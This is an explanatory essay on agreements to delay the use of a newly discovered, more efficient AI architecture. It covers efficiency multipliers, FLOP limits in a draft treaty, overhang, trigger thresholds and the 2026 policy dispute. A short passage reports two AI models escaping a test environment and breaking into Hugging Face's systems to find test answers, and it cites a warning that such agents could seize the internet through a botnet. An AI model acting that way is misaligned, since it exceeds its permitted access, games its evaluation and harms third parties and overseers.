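# Agreements to delay the use of a newly discovered, more efficient AI architecture, and the difficulty of verifying them

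## What a more efficient architecture is, and what holding one back would mean

A delay agreement is a commitment by researchers, companies or states not to use a newly discovered AI design beyond an agreed step until a set date or until some condition is met. The designs at issue match the performance of existing ones with far less computing power, say a tenth. Such agreements are part of a wider debate about slowing AI development, much of which concerns chips, computing power and finished models. A more efficient design matters to that debate because it lets people get more out of the chips they already own.

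### Architecture, training runs and FLOP

Chatbots and most other current AI systems are neural networks, which carry out very long sequences of simple arithmetic using a large number of adjustable values called parameters. A network's architecture is the arrangement of its parts and the route that information takes through them. The values of the parameters are set separately in a training run, a computation in which the network predicts a huge body of text piece by piece while a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions.

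Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses a common rule of thumb that this count is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^10 × 1.7 × 10^12, or 10^23, FLOP.

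The standard example of a change in architecture is the transformer replacing the LSTM. The LSTM ("long short-term memory") was the usual network for language until about 2017. It processes a text one word at a time and carries forward a running summary of fixed size. If the tenth word bears on the 500th, information about the tenth has to last through 490 updates of that summary. The transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017, uses no such summary and instead calculates, for each word, how relevant the other words in view are, then draws information from them directly in proportion to their relevance. During training it can do this for all the words of a passage at once, while an LSTM has to finish word 499 before it starts on word 500.

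That last feature suits modern chips, which do thousands of operations in parallel, but it saves time, not FLOP. The transformer also needs fewer operations to reach the same quality. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it needs about 77 times fewer at 2017 training budgets. That gain didn't require new chips or new text.

Architecture is one of several sources of what researchers call algorithmic progress, which is improvement that comes from better methods rather than more chips or data. Gundlach and colleagues also count, for example, changes to the procedure that adjusts the parameters and to how a developer splits a budget between a bigger model and more text. These changes can save computing too, and a few are so closely related to the network's design that engineers would disagree about whether to call them architecture.

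### The efficiency multiplier

Researchers usually measure how much better a new architecture is by how much less computing it needs to match the old one's performance. Ho and colleagues call a method twice as good as another if it gets the same result on a test with half the computing. Gundlach and colleagues express this as a formula. If the old method uses an amount of computing C, the gain is the number f(C) for which the new method performs just as well with only C / f(C). They call this number the "compute-equivalent gain", though "efficiency multiplier" is a plainer name.

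From this follows a second quantity, effective compute, which expresses a training run in terms of the old method:

effective compute = computing used × efficiency multiplier

If a new architecture is ten times more efficient than the old one, a training run of 10^23 FLOP achieves what would have taken 10^24 FLOP with the old design, so its effective compute is 10^24 FLOP.

A developer can use such an efficiency gain to spend less on a model or to build a better one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in 2025, which the blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) reproduces. With a twofold gain, a company could reach 40% on some coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million.

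The formula uses f(C) because the multiplier can vary with the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's lead over the LSTM widened as the runs grew. "Ten times better" therefore means ten times better at a particular size. An architecture with a measured multiplier of three on a small network may have a multiplier of thirty, or of one, on a large network.

Amodei said that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and "every once in a while" one of about 10. The blog post estimates that all changes to the core learning method since 2018, leaving aside the transformer and its proper tuning, together come to perhaps a factor of ten. It also suggests that Amodei's figures count some hardware gains a second time as gains from method. The writer admits to having no experience of training such models. Amodei has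 a great deal, but he was also guessing in public about matters his company keeps private. If Amodei is right, an agreement about tenfold discoveries would apply from time to time at every large laboratory. If the blog post is right, the last clear case is the transformer, and the agreement would be a precaution against a rare event.

### Five steps from the idea to the public

Delaying a new architecture means something different at each of the five steps from conception to public use: the idea, small tests, full-scale training, use inside the laboratory, and release.

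A more efficient architecture begins as a researcher's untested idea that a different design might learn more from the same amount of computing. Nobody knows yet how much more efficient it would be, and most such ideas fail. Delay at this stage could only mean not pursuing the idea or not sharing it, which amounts to a restriction on research or speech.

Small tests settle whether the idea deserves more money. The researcher trains small networks of the old and new designs in a range of sizes and compares how quickly their errors fall as computing grows. Gundlach and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in hindsight, using transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned both families in the same way and fitted their curves to runs from 10^16 FLOP upward. That is a ten-millionth of the 10^23 FLOP in the example above, and it was enough to show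 one design's advantage growing with scale. Extrapolating from these results to the largest models can go wrong, but the first good evidence of a major discovery may still cost very little. A delay that begins before the small tests therefore prevents the discoverer from learning whether there was anything to hold back, while a later one makes the discoverer wait after finding out.

Full-scale training is the first step that takes a lot of chips and money. Most people probably picture a delay at this step, where a design known to work goes unused. Anthropic did something similar with a model in late 2026, when it postponed the main first stage of its next training run by at least six weeks, according to Amodei, whom StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

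After a company trains a model, its own staff usually get it before anyone else. OpenAI treats this as a separate stage, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) has separate headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model runs in an isolated environment during research. Once staff use it for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, and OpenAI describes this move as a large change in risk. A safety review of the model and its safeguards must come before each move to the next stage.

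A delay at this fourth step would mean that the owner has the model but does not use it, even internally. Much of the worry about fast progress concerns what happens inside the laboratories. One of the main reasons Amodei (2026) gives for slowing down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is that AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. A company that trained a model with a new architecture and only kept it from the public could still use it to develop its successor.

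The last step is release, which gives outsiders access. If an agreement delays only release, the company can still train and use the architecture internally while customers wait. "Deployment" can mean full-scale training, internal use or release, depending on who is speaking, so a company that promises to delay "deployment" without defining it has promised very little.

### Why a method is not like a missile or a chip

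Most of what people know about limiting dangerous technology comes from limiting physical objects. Inspectors can count missiles, seal them or watch them being destroyed, which leaves the owner with fewer. Chips are made in factories, and their buyers have to ship, house and power them.

There may be little to hide in a new architecture, because a competent engineer could set out its essentials in a few pages of description or a few hundred lines of code. Some valuable methods can be stated in one sentence. An example from training methods, though not from architecture, is a 2022 correction to the accepted advice on how to divide a training budget. Researchers found that the number of parameters and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Ho and colleagues calculate that this correction cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the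 largest models of the time.

This case also shows that an improvement that is free to copy can be expensive to find. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two likely reasons why the mistake went uncorrected for years: it made little difference until training runs became very large, and exposing it took a series of expensive runs.

A discovery is hard to hold back for three reasons. First, copying a design leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, whereas a stolen crate of chips would be missed. Second, engineers who change employers still know the design, even if they return their laptops and sign confidentiality agreements. Third, rival laboratories can find it independently, since they work on the same problems with much the same training and published literature. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei describes the leading American companies as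 rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Those gaps are between models, which depend on chips and data as well as ideas, but they are still hard to reconcile with the idea that one laboratory could keep a large advantage in method to itself for many years.

The parties to a delay agreement can promise not to use what they know, and perhaps not to pass it on, but they cannot undo the discovery and have nothing to dismantle.

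One difference makes verification easier. Unlike a missile, an architecture is not dangerous until someone uses it to build a powerful model, which takes chips, electricity and data, and those are physical things that somebody can look for. Unfortunately, a more efficient architecture reduces the amount needed. If a project that once needed 10^24 FLOP now needs 10^23, it can use a tenth of the chips, or the same chips for a tenth of the time.

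### Where things stand in December 2026

None of the best-known agreements and pledges of 2026 obliges anyone to hold back a discovered architecture. Some other law or contract might, and ruling that out would require searching many countries' statutes. But people who want a binding slowdown write about it as something not yet achieved. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urges a pause in AI research followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal, for which draft plans already exist.

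The closest thing to an industry-wide agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed to internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the White House's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

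The companies' own statements also concern models and training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a laboratory continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published two months later, proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that the proposal names no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no consequence for a breach. Even with those gaps filled, a limit on capability would not restrict the methods used to reach it. A laboratory with an architecture ten times more efficient could use it freely until it reached the limit, which it would do sooner and more cheaply.

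Amodei's proposals come closer to covering methods in one respect: his September essay calls for outside evaluators with access like that of employees, who would assess training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. These evaluators might well see a new architecture before the public did. But the same essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents his ideas for legislation as an early outline.

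Companies keep methods secret from one another for commercial reasons. A trade secret differs from a delay because the company that owns it can use the method at full scale from the first day, and only its competitors have to wait.

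## Deciding whether to delay

Under a delay agreement, the discoverer would go without the new architecture, and so would everyone who might have benefited from cheaper AI. People who want such an agreement therefore have to show what the delay would achieve.

### Better methods undo limits on computing

Most plans for an enforced slowdown limit computing, since inspectors can find chips more easily than ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, outside monitored buildings, any cluster of more than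 16 NVIDIA H100 AI chips.

An H100 can do 989 × 10^12 operations a second, and a well-run training job gets about 40% of that in practice. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. Sixteen chips running all year therefore do

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

The forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take five years on such a cluster. Few people would start a training run whose result would be long out of date by the time it finished, so governments can leave small clusters alone.

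With an architecture ten times more efficient, 10^23 FLOP produces an equally good model, and the sixteen chips finish in six months. The project would still break the rules, because Scher and colleagues would require approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP, but it would use a cluster that is legal to own and that nobody inspects. To make the run take five years again, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to 1.6. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so the new limit would cover a room with five to sixteen home computers.

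Ordinary progress does the same damage more slowly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year. At that rate a tenfold saving takes about two years and governments can anticipate it, but a single discovery could arrive with little warning. The damage would depend on how much computing the discovery saved, and estimates differ widely even for the transformer. Scher and colleagues use a multiplier of 7.2, also from Ho and colleagues, which would cut the five years to about eight months. The factor of 77 from Gundlach and colleagues would cut them to 24 days.

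Scher and colleagues conclude that a limit on computing also requires a limit on research. MIRI's list of restricted subjects includes any training method that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". The argument for restricting research holds if there is a computing limit to protect, but as of December 2026 the United States and China have not agreed to one. The argument therefore supports including a research clause in a future treaty, but it gives a company little reason to withhold a discovery now.

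### Safety tests may not carry over

Treaty or no treaty, developers have done their safety work on existing models, and a new architecture might make some of it obsolete.

In September, Amodei gave some idea of how much this work depends on having the right models to study. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of that year could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compared studying them for signs of danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he now believes that an extra year or two of such work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He wasn't writing about architectures, but if the next generation of models has a different one, some of what researchers have learned from the present generation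 may apply only to transformers.

A new architecture would set back some tests more than others. Some tests put a model in a tempting situation and record what it does, and researchers can repeat these on any model if they have time. Tools that read a network's internal state are more likely to stop working. For example, a tool that looks up what a transformer has stored at the tenth word of a text would not work on an LSTM, which keeps a single running summary instead of a separate record for each word, so its makers would have to start again. Developers also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. An architecture that did more of this reasoning internally would give them less to read.

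A new architecture may be no more dangerous than the old one, and it might be easier to inspect, but nobody would know at first. A company that could train models for a tenth of the price would have a strong incentive to use the architecture before finding out. A delay would help researchers find out only if they could build and study smaller models of the new kind while it lasted. An agreement that stopped all work on the architecture would leave the same questions unanswered when it expired.

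### More people could build dangerous models

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to figures that Scher and colleagues collected. On the assumptions above, 400 H100s could do that training in a year. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 400 would have cost about $12.5 million. With an architecture ten times as efficient, 40 chips costing $1.25 million could do the training in a year. That is not many more chips than the sixteen or so at a well-funded university laboratory.

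That model is not a great threat, but the price of the first one that is would also be divided by ten. In the summer of 2026, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Only a few companies can pay for the most advanced models at today's prices. At a tenth of the price, more companies could, and some of them would have weaker safeguards or worse intentions.

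This argument holds only if other people learn the method that makes training cheaper, and a company could use its new architecture for a while without telling anyone. But full-scale use makes a leak more likely, since more engineers have to know the design, and rivals who saw the company's prices fall suddenly would know there was something to look for.

### Overhang

The best-known technical objection to pausing AI is overhang, the unused potential that builds up during a delay and is released all at once when the delay ends. This potential grows as companies keep buying chips without using the new architecture.

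Suppose a new architecture has an efficiency multiplier of 10, and developers hold it back for a year while the computing behind the largest training runs grows fourfold. That growth is close to the yearly rate that the research group Epoch AI measured for leading models up to 2024. Using the architecture at once would have raised effective compute tenfold. After the delay, the first run to use it has four times the computing and ten times the efficiency, so its effective compute is 40 times that of the largest run on the day of the discovery. In general, the jump is m × g^t, for a multiplier m, a yearly growth factor g and a delay of t years. A two-year delay at the same rates would make it 160-fold.

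How abrupt the jump is depends on what developers do in the meantime. The table shows the effective compute of the largest run at later moments, relative to the largest run on the day of the discovery, which is set to 1.

| Policy | Soon after the discovery | Just before the year ends | Just after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| New architecture held back, old one still in use | 1 | 4 | 40 |
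| All large training stopped, chip purchases continue | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| New architecture held back, computing capped | 1 | 1 | 10 |

On these figures, a delay doesn't lead to a stronger model at the end of the year than there would have been without one, but it changes when the gains arrive. Without a delay, people get a tenfold step and then a year of gradual growth in which to find the faults. If developers keep training with the old architecture during a delay, the gradual growth comes first and the tenfold step afterwards. The whole 40-fold jump comes at once only if large training runs stop altogether while chips accumulate.

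The actual jump could be larger. The multiplier may grow with the size of the run, as the transformer's did, so it might rise from 10 at discovery to something higher by the time the largest runs are four times bigger. Engineers who spend the year on small tests will also improve the design.

Governments could also cap computing, which would bring the jump back to tenfold, but a cap is a much larger demand than a delay on one method. Phasing in the architecture would be a smaller demand. The parties would first allow it only in runs a tenth the size of the largest existing ones. Effective compute would then stay level, and researchers could compare old and new models of equal strength, as the safety tests require. If the parties then raised the limit fourfold a year, the tenfold increase would take about 20 months. Overhang is therefore mainly a reason to plan how a delay ends. It is a reason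 not to delay at all only if nobody could enforce the plan.

### Rivals who have not signed

A delay binds only the people who agree to it, and others may find the same architecture. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These are guesses about catching up with frontier AI as a whole, which takes chips, data and many methods. Finding a single architecture could take more or less time.

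A large multiplier puts the second party to use the architecture at a serious disadvantage. If an outsider with a tenth of a signatory's computing power found an architecture ten times as efficient, it would match the signatory in effective compute. An outsider with a fifth would have twice as much. Companies in the same country also fear falling behind each other. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less careful rivals.

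Scher and colleagues would bring outsiders into the agreement. They expect that the United States and China together could get nearly all other states to join by offering security and access to AI for permitted uses, and by imposing sanctions where those offers fail. That expectation is optimistic, but recruiting other states is the right kind of approach for a long delay.

Signatories to a short delay can reduce the risk of falling behind an outsider by agreeing that the delay ends if an outsider uses the architecture. If they have already tested it on small networks, they can then start full-scale training immediately, and they lose only the few months that training takes. This makes the delay much less risky than one with a fixed end date. However, the signatories have to notice the outsider's use, which may be hard if the outsider doesn't disclose it.

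### Lost benefits and private knowledge

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, an example of the harm a delay can do. Altman and Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, also cite scientific discovery, new businesses and defence against cyberattacks as benefits. Cheaper training would also let university researchers, including some safety researchers, work on strong models that universities can't afford now.

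Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up some useful AI, although it would keep existing models in use and exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. A delay on one architecture could give up even less. An agreement could let developers use the new design to build today's models for less money but forbid them to build better ones with it. Customers would then get today's AI more cheaply during the delay, but they would have to wait for new abilities that might have helped cure diseases.

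This compromise suits people who worry about untested models at the frontier, but it doesn't help those who worry about cheap training in many hands, because every permitted use teaches more engineers the method. Drafters would have to decide which concern the agreement is meant to address.

A delay also leaves the discovery with the few people who already know it, who would know how to get ten times more out of every chip and would have promised not to. OpenAI lists preventing concentrated power among the merits of commercial competition, and a delay suspends competition on the most important point.

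Scher and colleagues face a similar complaint, that their treaty could help authoritarian governments. They concede that states could abuse its central facilities and its tracking of researchers. They reply that narrow powers, control by several states and openness about procedures would limit the abuse, and that the present course is worse because it might leave perhaps one to ten individuals in control of a superintelligence. That comparison works for a treaty that prevents superintelligence, but less well for a delay on one architecture, where the dangerous knowledge exists from the start and the agreement itself restricts it to a small group. Outside inspectors would reduce this risk, but supporters of delay cannot dismiss it.

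### The dispute of 2026

The public debate in 2026 was about slowing AI as a whole. Much of it also applies to delaying a new architecture, and it gives some idea of who might sign an agreement.

On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. A reliable way to hold back a newly discovered architecture would be one such tool. As Nolan reports, they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause but did want the option of one. They worried most about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand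 or control them.

In September Amodei asked for a slowdown. He wrote that AI's part in building its successors had sped progress up sharply since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that safety work was falling behind. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he argued that a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would do little harm to a country's strategic position, and compared it with Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side its deterrent. But he opposes a halt, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable" in November, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely.

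Lifland thinks this underestimates the problem. His group, the AI Futures Project, believes that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. It expects the work to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it thinks the time has to come from an international deal. The group urges an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed, it would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Scher and colleagues have a delay of decades in mind. They regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable and doubt that five years would be enough.

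Altman and Brockman's November proposal is based on a different worry, that even perfectly aligned AI, meaning AI with the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control that way. But they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and their proposed limits would not apply to methods.

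President Trump rejected the September call within two days. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar, *Pacing The Frontier*). His adviser David Sacks said that companies should make their own products safe and slow down on their own if they had to. Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss safety, which Sacks said felt like bargaining, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Sacks was willing to accept some transparency and auditing standards, provided the auditors were truly independent.

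A delay agreement raises a more awkward antitrust question than most safety measures do, because competitors who promise one another not to use a cheaper way of making their product look a lot like a cartel. According to ABC News, Altman said that his company didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. But a company can run safety tests without a promise from its rivals, while a joint delay consists of such promises.

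The administration's actions have been less consistent than its speeches. In the two months before the July letter it restricted several new models, and Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Yet Amodei credits the White House with taking steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Congress is divided, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks neither major legislation nor global cooperation is likely before a serious incident.

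Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TechRadar. Guo was objecting to how Amodei had made his case, and he didn't address whether China would hold back a discovery if the United States did the same.

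Everyone in the dispute assumes that the pace of research matters. If hospitals and offices are slow to adopt AI, an architecture ten times better would take a long time to change much there, and slow adoption would already provide the extra time that a delay is meant to secure. But an AI company could use a new architecture in its own research almost at once.

### When a delay gains more than it costs

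An agreement to delay is worth enforcing only if the discovery is large. If efficiency triples each year, an architecture 1.2 times as efficient as existing ones is equivalent to two months of ordinary progress, which is too little to justify enforcing any agreement. An architecture 10 times as efficient is equivalent to about two years of progress.

Somebody also has to use the time, because a delay in which everybody just waits has all the same drawbacks and doesn't reduce the risk. Safety researchers could test models with the new architecture, for example, or governments could lower a limit on chips and find the clusters that now exceed it.

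How long a delay should last depends on who joins it. If the estimates by Scher and colleagues are roughly right, a delay of more than about six months by the United States alone would mostly give away its lead, while a joint delay with China might last a couple of years before outsiders mattered. When the delay ends, the parties need a way to phase in the architecture or a cap on computing power. They also need enough confidence in one another's compliance that none starts using the architecture early out of fear.

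A short delay is the easiest to defend in December 2026, because there is no limit on computing to protect and the US government opposes slowing down. The leading companies would agree to study a new architecture for a few months before any of them trained a full-scale model with it, and the agreement would lapse if an outsider did so first. Even a short delay would require a solution to the antitrust problem. A delay of years makes sense only within a treaty that includes China and limits computing. The case for delay is much stronger there, because the treaty's limits would stop working without some control on new methods.

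## Defining which discoveries trigger the delay

If the leading companies agreed to hold back new architectures for a few months, they would first have to define which discoveries count. An agreement that covered every routine improvement of about 1.2-fold would halt ordinary engineering. If it covered only large discoveries, someone would have to identify them early, which is difficult because the measured size of an improvement depends on the scale of the test and the baseline used for comparison.

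### Measuring an efficiency multiplier

To compare two architectures, engineers train networks of the old design in several sizes and record how many FLOP each one took and its loss on text it had not seen. The loss is a penalty for poor prediction. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. A network that was certain and right scores 0, and one that gave the right token an even chance scores 0.69. The engineers average these scores over the whole text. They repeat all this with the new design and fit a curve to each set of results, usually of the form

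loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the computing used, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes because text can't be predicted perfectly, and A and α are constants chosen to fit the curve to the results. A larger α means the loss falls faster as computing grows.

To get the multiplier, the engineers choose a loss, read off how much computing each design needs to reach it, and divide. If the new design's curve has B and β in place of A and α, and E is the same for both, the efficiency multiplier is

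f(C) = (A/B)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the multiplier is the same for runs of every size. If β is larger, the multiplier increases with run size.

Gundlach and colleagues found both kinds of improvement in the history of language models. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its components, such as the procedure for adjusting the parameters or the way the network tracks word order, with older versions one at a time. Most of the newer versions improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from the LSTM to the transformer, gives 21.7, but when they compared the complete modern transformer with the LSTM directly, the gain was 7.9. Because improvements can overlap, multiplying their separate gains can overstate their combined effect.

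They then fitted curves to the LSTM, the modern transformer and a transformer without its main post-2017 improvements. As computing increased, the two transformers' losses fell at nearly the same rate, so the later improvements cut the computing needed by about the same factor at every scale. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly. At a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the modern transformer, and at a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves gives the factor of 77 at the 2017 scale and a factor of 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the 2023 scale.

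The factor of 352 compares the LSTM with an early transformer whose developers still followed the mistaken advice about dividing a training budget. Correcting that advice gives a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements give another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the total are calculated from their logarithms, and log 352 is 72% of log 3,360. On this estimate, a single change of architecture accounts for almost three quarters of the progress in training efficiency up to 2023.

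The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the networks that Gundlach and colleagues trained, and a small error in the LSTM's α would change it a lot. Few researchers have tried to tune large LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap. But the widening from 7.9 to 29 depends on far less extrapolation.

A small test can therefore badly understate a discovery. If an agreement had covered gains of tenfold or more and the testers had stopped at the smallest scale, the transformer's score of 7.9 would have exempted it. The 2017 version lacked the later improvements and would have scored lower still. Gundlach and colleagues add that some designs might do worse than the old ones in small runs and better only in large ones.

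Drafters can deal with much of this problem by applying the rule to the projected multiplier instead of the measured one. Suppose a new design is 3 times as efficient as the old one in runs of 10^18 FLOP and 6 times as efficient in runs of 10^20. If the multiplier keeps doubling with each hundredfold increase in computing, it will reach 48 at 10^26 FLOP. If it instead grows 1.7-fold or 2.3-fold per hundredfold increase, it will reach 29 or 73. This range is wide, but all of it is well above ten. The tests also take little computing, since one H100 chip can do 10^20 FLOP in about three days.

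### A rule in words

MIRI's draft treaty restricts research into methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computing that training needs. Such a rule covers methods that nobody foresaw when drafting it, and because it sets no numerical threshold, engineers can't design a method to fall just below one.

If the delay applied only to "dramatic" discoveries, companies would disagree about which ones qualified. The 2022 correction to the advice on training budgets cut the compute needed by a factor of two to four. Mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts, cuts it by a factor of about two, according to the estimates that Gundlach and colleagues use. Neither sounds dramatic beside the transformer, but halving the compute for a $100 million training run would save $50 million. A company that found such a method would call it routine so that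 it could use it immediately, and its rivals would object. Courts would be unlikely to settle what "dramatic" means, because discoveries on this scale are too rare to produce many cases and the evidence would be secret.

Companies can agree on a numerical threshold more easily before the discovery, when none of them knows who will make it. A verbal definition would still be a useful supplement if the parties let a standing panel rule on methods that the threshold doesn't fit.

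### A rule with a number

A rule that covers "any architecture at least ten times as efficient" has to specify the old design, the size of run, the test text and how hard the testers must try to make the old design work well. The last item is important because better tuning can shrink the measured gap between two methods. For years researchers believed that SGD, an older procedure for adjusting parameters, was much worse for transformers than its successor, Adam. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train transformers with SGD on large batches of text, but they cite another group that found only a very small difference with the right settings. A company that wanted to escape the rule could spend heavily on tuning the old design, which would lower the new one's multiplier without any false reporting.

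A company could also reach a tenfold gain in small steps. Ten improvements of 1.26-fold multiply to tenfold:

1.26^10 ≈ 10.1

None of the ten improvements comes near the limit. A company making 1.2-fold improvements, the size Amodei calls routine, would need thirteen. Because improvements overlap, the real number would probably be higher. The measured gain of 7.9-fold is about two thirds of the predicted 21.7-fold on a logarithmic scale. With the same shortfall, a company would need about fifteen 1.26-fold improvements. That is no great obstacle to a company that makes such improvements all the time. It could also introduce one large discovery in parts.

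The rule could instead compare every new design with one fixed reference, such as the best design in use when the parties signed, so that small steps add up. But about two years of ordinary progress would then trigger the delay too. The agreement would slow all improvement in methods, which some people want, rather than only delaying large discoveries.

A fixed reference also goes out of date, which can cause false alarms. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains one design, a transformer with mixture of experts, in ever larger runs. The design's efficiency multiplier stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer, but grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's lead widens with scale. With the LSTM as reference, the developer would cross a tenfold threshold in under five years just by buying chips, without discovering anything.

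A better rule would compare each new design with the best one from twelve months earlier, using training runs of the same size. Small improvements within the same year would count together, and a tripling of efficiency would be allowed. A company could still avoid the rule by making a 1.26-fold improvement every two months, which comes to fourfold a year. But that is not much faster than ordinary progress, and it would leave time to test each change.

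Gundlach and colleagues point out that a FLOP-based measure doesn't count gains from methods that make chips finish the same number of operations sooner. A treaty that relies on small clusters being too slow would have to count time on a standard chip as well as FLOP.

### A limit on pretraining loss

The parties could avoid comparing architectures by limiting the loss a model may reach at the end of pretraining, the first main stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. That loss reflects everything that went into pretraining: chips, data, architecture and small refinements. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that better prediction is the main source of new abilities in AI. Perplexity is the same quantity as loss on another scale. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity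 of 2, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

To support the proposal, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's own models. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). An unreleased model from November scored 0.732. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026. At that rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

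Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example is a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning.

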